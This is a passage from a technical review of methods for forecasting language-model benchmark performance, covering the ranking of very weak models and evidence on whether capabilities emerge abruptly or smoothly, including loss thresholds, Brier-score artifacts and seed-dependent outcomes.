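A developer who has the models' accuracies on four benchmarks could also rank them by average accuracy and assume a similar order on the fifth. Good models tend to be good at many things, so this might work well, but Patel and colleagues don't report how it compares with their method. Their method has a clearer advantage for a new model with no benchmark scores, because it needs only one reading of the solutions. A weighted sum of only three statistics had a mean correlation of 0.78, so most of the benefit doesn't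 require all 80.

### Ranking models that almost always fail

Van Adrichem and colleagues ran the hardest ranking test. They chose seven models that solve 0.06% to 0.81% of AIME problems, and another seven that solve 1.7% to 3.0% of a set of questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). With one attempt at each of the 60 AIME problems, even the best model in the first group would solve only about half a problem on average. To establish the true order, they sampled 4,096 answers per AIME problem and 1,024 per HLE question from each model, and kept only models whose order was statistically reliable.

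Agreement was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs ranked in the right order minus the share ranked in the wrong order. It is 1 for a perfect ranking and averages 0 for guessing. Seven models form 21 pairs.

Ranking the models by their average log-loss on worked solutions gave a τ of 0.33 on AIME, with 14 pairs of models ordered correctly and 7 incorrectly. On HLE, τ was −0.05, with 10 pairs correct and 11 incorrect. For comparison, rBridge's decision accuracy of 80.8% on datasets corresponds to a τ of 0.62. The log-loss ranking is still useful on AIME because it needs no sampling, and ordinary sampling took about two attempts per problem to match it.

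Partial hints worked better. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave each model one attempt per problem with a truncation hint, varying its length from problem to problem. Any further attempts had no hint. They put both scores on a common scale and combined them:

ranking score = (1 − α) × hinted score + α × unhinted score

α = (k − 1)/(k − 1 + 8)

where k is the total number of attempts per problem. With one attempt, only the hinted score counts. With nine, the two count equally, and after that the unhinted score dominates. The reason for the shift is that hints make the differences between models easier to see but may slightly change their order, an error that more sampling won't remove.

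With one attempt per problem, the hinted ranking's τ was higher than ordinary sampling's by 0.33 on AIME and 0.27 on HLE. Ordinary sampling needed about five attempts per problem on AIME and six on HLE to catch up. The formula guarantees that the advantage disappears with many attempts.

The HLE result may be due as much to the benchmark as to the log-loss. In the true order, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters ranks above Qwen2.5 with 32 billion, with scores of 2.6% and 2.4%. On AIME, the larger model solves 13% of the problems and the smaller one less than 1%. The smaller model is unlikely to be better at expert-level questions, so scores this low on HLE probably depend heavily on guessable answers, formatting or mistakes by the AI model that grades the answers. A reasonable measure of ability could therefore rank the models differently.

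Van Adrichem and colleagues found a related problem when they ranked the same models by pass@k. On AIME, the order stayed the same up to 50 attempts. On HLE, the agreement between the pass@k ranking and the ranking by average accuracy fell from a τ of 0.62 at 5 attempts to 0.05 at 50. A developer has to decide whether "better" means a higher average success rate or being able to solve more of the problems at all before asking which proxy ranks very weak models correctly.

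### What each method needs and where researchers have tested it

No study has run all the methods on one set of models. The table lists what a developer needs to use each one, what it predicts, and the main tests so far.

| Method | What it needs | What it predicts | Main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token edit distance | Reference answers, and a larger model of known accuracy | Accuracy, through a fitted curve | 1B proxy with 13B and 32B targets, six benchmarks |
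| Probability of the correct answer | Reference answers and the proxy's token probabilities | Order of datasets, or accuracy through a fitted curve | 25 datasets with a 1B target; model ladders with 7B and 13B targets |
| iSFT | Task training data, one tuning run per checkpoint, and a larger model of known accuracy | Accuracy, through a fitted curve | 1B proxy with 13B and 32B targets, four benchmarks |
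| Emergence law | Task training data and dozens of tuning runs | Loss at which accuracy leaves its floor | 3B checkpoints, checked on models up to 13B, four benchmarks |
| rBridge | Solutions and token probabilities from a stronger model; a larger model of known accuracy for forecasts | Accuracy, or order of datasets | 1B proxy with 13B and 32B targets, six benchmarks; 25 datasets, two benchmarks |
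| Statistics of Patel and colleagues | Text of expert solutions, and known accuracies to select or combine the statistics | Order of models or datasets, or accuracy later in a run | 18 reasoning models; 25 datasets; one 7B training run |
| PassUntil | An automatic way to check answers, and up to 100,000 attempts per problem | Accuracy of a larger model in the same series | Models up to 2.4B, on code and short tasks |
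| Partial hints | Checked solutions, and for logit mixing a suitable teacher | Accuracy from near-zero scores, or order of weak models | Delphi and four families of further-trained models; two sets of seven weak models |

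## Whether capabilities appear suddenly or smoothly

All these methods extend a trend from weaker models to a stronger one, which works only if the weaker models show some sign of the capability. Researchers have argued since 2022 about whether they always do. Part of the disagreement is about definitions, because "sudden" or "discontinuous" can mean four different things.

| Claim | What a researcher would observe |
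|---|---|
| The score jumps | Accuracy stays near its floor, then climbs steeply over a small increase in scale |
| A continuous metric has a threshold | The probability of the correct answer, or a similar measure, stays flat and then bends |
| Training runs split by seed | Runs that differ only in their random seed form separate groups of successes and failures |
| Small models give no basis for prediction | Nothing measured on models below the rise helps to forecast it |

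The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses "phase transition" for any qualitative shift in a model, whether or not it is discontinuous. Forecasters need finer distinctions, because each of the four claims would cause problems for different methods.

### How the four claims come apart

Accuracy can jump while a continuous metric improves smoothly. The p^L formula predicts this for long answers, and Wu and Lo also found it in a multiple-choice task, BIG-Bench's Persian-QA. Across 56 models, accuracy stayed flat and then rose sharply, while a score based on the probability of the correct option rose smoothly.

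A continuous metric can also have a threshold even when accuracy doesn't jump. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test stays at 25% until pretraining loss falls to 2.2 nats, then rises by 20 percentage points for each further nat of reduction. The probability of the correct option might also change slope at 2.2. A model with a loss of 2.1 would score only 27%.

Training runs that differ only in random seed can get very different scores, even when average accuracy rises steadily with model size. Suppose every run either learns a task perfectly or scores zero, and the chance of learning it is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. Average accuracy across many runs rises by 20 points at each step. A researcher who trains only one model of each size has a 57% chance of seeing a single jump from 0 to 100%, at a size that depends on luck, and a 41% chance of seeing the score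 fall at least once as size increases.

A gradual trend can be unpredictable if it is noisy or later changes direction, and an abrupt change can be predictable. Induction heads are an example of the second case. These parts of a transformer look for an earlier copy of the current token and predict whatever followed it, and they form during a short stretch of pretraining. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) reports training runs with six combinations of batch size and context length, using three seeds for each. The timing barely differed between seeds. A simple formula based on batch size and context length matched the number of training tokens at which the heads formed, although this check used the same six combinations to which the formula had been fitted.

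### A threshold in pretraining loss

The main evidence for thresholds under continuous metrics comes from Du and colleagues, in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on up to 3 trillion tokens of the same mixture of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on twelve benchmarks.

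On eight benchmarks, including HellaSwag and the reading test RACE, accuracy rose from the start as pretraining loss fell. On the other four (MMLU, GSM8K, a Chinese translation of GSM8K, and the Chinese exam benchmark C-Eval), all three models did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then they improved gradually.

Du and colleagues then rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous metrics. The first was the probability of the correct option, apparently as a share of the total probability of the listed options, since they compare it with a guessing level. It also stayed at that level until the loss fell below the threshold, so all-or-nothing scoring can't have created the threshold on these two benchmarks. The second was the Brier score, where lower is better. It also beat its guessing level only below the threshold, but it had already been falling before that, which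 looks like earlier progress.

The value of 2.2 applies only to these models, because loss depends on the tokenizer and the training text. All four benchmarks may also have shared it by coincidence. In the OpenLLaMA models that Snell and colleagues studied, the bend came at a higher loss on GSM8K than on MMLU.

### Why a Brier score can fall without any learning

The Brier score penalises a model for being confidently wrong, so a model can improve its score just by becoming less confident. For example, if three models ignore the question and each assign fixed probabilities to A, B, C and D, on a test where each letter is correct equally often, the model whose probabilities are closest to equal will score best.

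| Probabilities for A, B, C and D | Accuracy | Average probability of the correct option | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 25% | 0.25 | 1.02 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 25% | 0.25 | 0.75 |

For the model in the top row, the squared errors add up to 0 on the quarter of questions where A is right and 2 on the rest, for an average of 1.5. In general, the Brier score of a model that ignores the question is 0.5 plus the sum of its squared probabilities. That sum is smallest when the four probabilities are equal, so the best score such a model can get is 0.75.

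Real models can behave like the one in the top row. *Capability-Stratified Degradation in Ternary Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answered "A" to 98.6% of MMLU's 14,042 questions and scored 22.97%. If further training made that model spread its probability evenly over the letters, its Brier score would halve even though the model had learned no new facts.

Du and colleagues conclude that a fall in the Brier score should not count as real improvement on the task while the score remains above 0.75. This is slightly too strong, because a model that puts all its probability on one option and is right 40% of the time has a Brier score of 1.2, even though its accuracy is above chance. Interpreting the Brier score therefore also requires accuracy or the probability of the correct option. Both were at chance level in their models, so their conclusion holds there.

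They use the same argument against the 2023 test in which LaMDA's jumps disappeared under the Brier score. They suspect that Schaeffer and colleagues divided the scores by the number of options, in which case random guessing would score 0.25 with two options, 0.19 with four and 0.16 with five. If so, only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing, and the smooth improvement among the smaller models may show only that they became less confident.

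### Thresholds in other models

Snell and colleagues tested OpenLLaMA models on MMLU with five examples in the prompt and on CommonsenseQA with six. Performance rose abruptly from its floor on both accuracy and a continuous metric based on the model's log-probabilities. Once a model has learned the format of MMLU's lettered questions, it makes little difference whether such a metric uses the correct letter's probability over the whole vocabulary or its share of the probability on the answer letters.

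These tests all used multiple-choice questions. Neither group reports a continuous metric for GSM8K, so its threshold could still result from exact-match scoring. Gu and colleagues (2025), whose work Berti and colleagues review, provide some evidence from another kind of task, in which they mixed synthetic biographies into web text and measured how well models learned the facts. Learning changed abruptly with model size and with the proportion of biographies, and both transitions also appeared in validation loss, which is continuous.

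### Opposite trends on easy and hard questions

An average can stay flat even though the model is changing. Wu and Lo argue that this happens before emergence, because small models get better at some questions while getting worse at others. They divided each benchmark's questions into groups by difficulty and scored each group with a variant of the Brier score:

score = −(1 − p_choices(correct))²

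Here p_choices(correct) is again the correct option's share of the probability, and a higher score is better. Unlike the ordinary Brier score, this score does not depend on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

One study examined six multiple-choice tasks on which accuracy shows emergence, including MMLU and arithmetic. As training compute increased, scores on the easiest questions rose, fell, and then rose again, while scores on the hardest questions fell and then rose. The two trends roughly cancelled out, so the average began to climb only when scores on the easy questions started rising again, at about 3 × 10^22 operations for MMLU. The pattern was much clearer on some tasks than on others.

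Wu and Lo illustrate the opposite trends with two MMLU questions, using Pythia models that are all well below the point of emergence. One question asks which of four foods is made from cacao seeds. The other asks what changes when light reflects from a smooth surface, and the correct option is "None of these".

| Model | Probability of "chocolate" | Probability of "None of these" |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 0.37 | 0.11 |
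| Pythia 160M | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.32 | 0.18 |

Wu and Lo suggest that, for the hard questions, models first learn an easier task that leads them to the wrong answer. One question asks which way heat doesn't flow, according to the second law of thermodynamics. Small models gave more probability to the direction heat does flow, as if "doesn't" were missing. A larger model can do worse at first because it is better at the easier task.

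One proposed explanation for the results on easy questions is double descent, in which a growing network starts to fit noise in its training data and gets worse before it gets better. But Du and colleagues note that language models usually underfit their pretraining data, which makes this explanation less convincing.

The way Wu and Lo sorted the questions may have created part of the pattern. They rated difficulty by how well models below the point of emergence had done, then plotted the scores of those same models. Suppose the smallest models spread their probability evenly across the answers, while medium-sized models have strong preferences that are no better than guesses. Questions on which those preferences happened to be right would go into the easy group, and the others into the hard group. As models grew, scores would then seem to rise in the easy group and fall in the hard group,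 even if all the questions were equally difficult. Difficulty ratings from people would avoid this problem. However, the same sorting produced no opposite trends on three tasks without emergence, including ARC and HellaSwag, so it probably isn't the whole explanation.

Wu and Lo also used their account to build a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. Using only models below the point of emergence, they fit one polynomial to performance on the easiest third of the questions and another to performance on the hardest third, average the two, and convert the result into accuracy with a linear function. On MMLU, this method predicted the rise in accuracy beyond that point, while a sigmoid fitted to the same models' accuracy did not.

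The forecast depends on choices that would be hard to make in advance. Wu and Lo identified the point of emergence by eye from the full accuracy curve. They also chose a fifth-degree polynomial for easy questions and a second-degree one for hard questions from the shapes they had seen. Higher degrees forecast poorly, and the fifth-degree curve also forecast poorly on MMLU when they left out the models above about 2 × 10^22 operations. The result supports looking at groups of questions separately, but it is weak evidence that the method would have predicted the rise in advance.

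### Hundreds of runs with different seeds

Scaling studies usually train one model of each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues trained hundreds to see whether they behaved alike. Models of the same size had the same data and settings but different random seeds.

One task was to add long numbers, writing the digits of the answer in reverse order. The models trained on examples of up to 35 digits and had to generalise to 40. Zhao and colleagues varied the size of these small transformers by changing either the number of layers or the width of each layer. They trained 200 models per size on addition and 250 per size on a second task, counting from one number to another.

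At many sizes, runs clustered at either high or low accuracy. As the models grew, the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. But on addition, the share of runs that scored above 20% rose gradually over most of the size range, as did their average accuracy. However, highly successful runs appeared suddenly when models reached three layers, or two attention heads per layer. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the smallest capacity that can learn the task. Success became the most common outcome only at a larger size.

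A curve drawn from one run per model size can look sharp or smooth by chance. Zhao and colleagues show one seed for which counting accuracy jumps and another for which it rises almost in a straight line. Using the same seed at every size does not help, because a seed produces unrelated starting parameters in models of different sizes.

To check whether exact match had created the clusters, they measured the loss on each token of the correct answer, given all the earlier tokens, and recorded the highest. The clusters remained under this continuous measure. But it depends only on the worst token, so it is closer to exact match than an average loss would be. They chose it because errors were rare and an average over the whole sequence would have hidden them.

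### Clusters in language models

Pretraining a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues took the finished Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters and reset the weights in the final attention layer and the output layer to random values. They then trained each model on a mixture of news text and MMLU training questions.

When MMLU data made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5B model scored near 0% on MMLU. At 10%, the 80 copies split into one group near 0% and another at or above the guessing level of 25%. Above 20%, all copies scored around or above 25%. The 1.5B model consistently reached that level with 10% MMLU data.

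The clusters also appeared in the average negative log-likelihood. For the 0.5B model with 10% MMLU data, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the distribution had a single peak (p < 0.001). The distribution of general training loss across 80 seeds had one smooth peak, so a developer who monitored only that loss would not know which runs had failed.

A score near 0% on a four-option test can't come from a lack of knowledge, since guessing would give 25%. The copies in the low cluster failed to answer in the required format. This experiment shows that learning to use the format can depend on the seed, but it gives little evidence about whether knowledge or reasoning does too. All the copies also started with the same pretrained lower layers.

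A third experiment comes closer to showing a difference in what models learn. Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to turn statements into questions. From "The dog that can bark has slept", English grammar gives "Has the dog that can bark slept?", whereas a model that moves the first auxiliary verb writes "Can the dog that bark has slept?" The training questions fit both rules, so only the test questions could show which one a model had learned. With one training mixture, three-layer models mostly scored around 70% and applied neither rule consistently. Most six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently. Scores therefore varied more between runs in the larger models, even though each run followed a rule more consistently.

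A follow-up, *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026), studied ordinary pretraining using Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters and ten seeds at each size. Some abilities appeared abruptly and at random points in training, when the model learned which earlier tokens to attend to for the task.

It is less clear whether larger models split this way on standard benchmarks. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for three seeds of a 3B model. Three seeds are too few to rule out occasional failures, because if 20% of runs failed, three runs would all succeed about half the time. An average over many benchmarks could also hide a split on one of them. In the same experiment, the measured effect of a training change on a grammar test ranged from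 −0.3 to +0.9 points across seeds.

A model can also switch back and forth between behaviours during a single pretraining run. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) found this on a specially designed set of tests, even when the score was the difference between the probabilities of the correct and incorrect answers. Performance on ten common datasets was stable. If performance on an ability fluctuates in the same way as on the specially designed tests, a forecast could depend on which checkpoint the developer used.

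### A bend is not a jump

Researchers who think capabilities improve smoothly can accept much of this evidence and still reject the word "discontinuous". The hinge formula that Snell and colleagues use is continuous, so accuracy's rate of improvement changes at the bend, but accuracy itself doesn't jump. Du and colleagues themselves describe gradual improvement below the threshold.

A true bend is also hard to distinguish from a smooth curve whose early rise is too small to measure. Suppose a benchmark has 14,042 questions, as MMLU does, and accuracy on it follows an S-shaped curve from 25% to 100%. The standard error near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points, so early gains smaller than that would be hard to detect.

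| Pretraining loss | Accuracy above guessing (points) |
|---|---|
| 2.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.3 | 0.5 |
| 2.2 | 1.3 |
| 2.1 | 3.6 |
| 2.0 | 8.9 |

A researcher would probably report a threshold between 2.2 and 2.3, although this curve has none. The published results therefore cannot show that learning starts at an exact loss. They do show that on MMLU and C-Eval, the probability of the correct option does not clearly improve before accuracy starts to rise, so it gives forecasters no clear early signal on these benchmarks.

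### Thresholds from answer formats

Nearly all of this evidence includes MMLU, whose usual format may cause some of the thresholds. *OLMES* (2024), a proposed standard for evaluating language models, points out that choosing among lettered options is unnatural for a model trained only to continue text. Zhao and colleagues' low cluster and the model that nearly always answered "A" both show how a format can keep a score low. Bhagia and colleagues' small models beat chance on MMLU in the cloze format, which suggests that models have some of the relevant knowledge before their lettered scores reflect it.

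But format can't fully explain Du and colleagues' results. RACE also consists of multiple-choice exam questions with examples in the prompt, and their models improved on it from the start. If weak models could use the format on RACE, it should not have stopped them completely on MMLU. Du and colleagues attribute the difference to difficulty, because RACE supplies a passage containing the information, while MMLU requires broad knowledge. Format and difficulty could also both matter, if a weak model can manage the format when the answer is easy to find but not when it also has to recall an obscure fact.

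GSM8K had a similar threshold, although it isn't multiple-choice. Its format has other requirements (for example, models must write out their working and a final number), and exact-match scoring hides partial progress. The cloze format doesn't help with GSM8K, and even on multiple-choice tests it can't properly handle options such as "none of the above".

### Thresholds from averaging and from too few models

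Averaging scores across questions can create a bend in the performance curve, either because performance rises on some questions and falls on others, or because a fast-improving group of questions overtakes a slow one, as in one explanation of accelerated emergence. Averaging can also hide abrupt changes. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) discusses a theory in which a model learns many small skills, each at a particular scale. In this theory, a capability that needs only one skill appears abruptly, while one that draws on many can improve smoothly. A smooth benchmark average is therefore weak evidence that the individual abilities behind it improve smoothly.

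Averaging over questions does not easily explain the clusters that Zhao and colleagues found. They used the same test for every run, and in the grammar experiment some runs scored 100% and others 0%. A mixture of easy and hard questions would not produce that difference between runs.

Testing only a few models can make a smooth curve look like a jump. Suppose accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, and a researcher tests five models, each with ten times the compute of the one before. The scores might be 0%, 0.2%, 12%, 88% and 99.8%. Three more models, with compute between that of the third and fourth, could score 27%, 50% and 73%, and the jump would then look like a steep slope.

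Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) make this objection to the original evidence for emergence in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. They pooled public models from many families to fill in the gaps, and found smooth S-shaped curves on four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. This weakens the claim that scores on those tasks jump, but it does not show that the rise could have been predicted from models at the floor alone, because, as Wu and Lo point out, forecasts of this kind usually include models that already score above it.

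Sun and Wang (2025), also reviewed by Berti and colleagues, analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 on another six, and found no sharp transition on any of them. But they fitted curves that are smooth by design, and they pooled models whose scores may start to rise at different sizes, which would give a gradual curve even if each rise were sharp.

The shortage of models does not explain the loss thresholds. Du and colleagues had roughly 200 checkpoints from their three main runs, and checkpoints from different model sizes followed the same curve. Checkpoints from the same run are not independent, so they are less informative than 200 separate models, but they leave no large gaps in which a gradual early rise could go undetected.

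### What a successful forecast would show

Each forecasting method makes its own assumption about how a capability develops, and a success supports only that assumption.

| Method | What it assumes | What success would not show |
|---|---|---|
| Token edit distance | Errors fall steadily before exact match rises | That exact match rises gradually |
| Probability of the correct answer | The probability changes before accuracy, and a stable curve links the two | That the probability has no threshold on other tasks |
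| Emergence law | Accuracy bends once, and more fine-tuning data moves the bend in a regular way | That the bend is a true threshold |
| Trace scores, including rBridge | Likelihood on good solutions keeps a stable relationship with accuracy | That the model's own solutions improve smoothly |
| PassUntil | The success rate is above zero and follows a straight line after two logarithms | That other tasks have no accelerated emergence |
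| Partial hints | A given amount of help is worth the same amount of compute at every scale | That unhinted accuracy rises gradually |

Snell and colleagues chose a hinge for the emergence law because it was convenient. They had not shown that accuracy has a sharp corner, and a hinge fitted to the smooth S-shaped curve in the earlier example would also have a bend. The bend in the emergence law is therefore not evidence of a threshold. Their test with a continuous metric is separate evidence and would remain valid even if the emergence law failed.

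Accuracy can jump even when a proxy improves smoothly. Suppose three models have average losses of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.90 nats on worked solutions and solve 1%, 2% and 30% of the problems. A developer could predict the jump to 30% from the loss only if they already knew the curve relating loss to accuracy.

A reliable forecast made entirely from models that score at floor on a task is evidence against the claim that small models give no basis for prediction, at least for that task. Van Adrichem and colleagues' forecast on GSM8K, which used hints, is a good example because the small models scored near zero without them. A failed forecast is weaker evidence for the claim, because another measurement might have worked.

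If runs succeed or fail depending on the random seed, even a perfect method can only give a probability of success. Zhao and colleagues argue that forecasters should predict both the chance that a run succeeds and how well a successful run would score. Estimating that chance takes many runs. If 30% of runs succeed, estimating the rate from ten runs gives a standard error of about 14 percentage points. The forecast for the target model would also be hard to check, because a developer who predicts a 70% chance of success and then trains one large model learns only whether that run succeeded.
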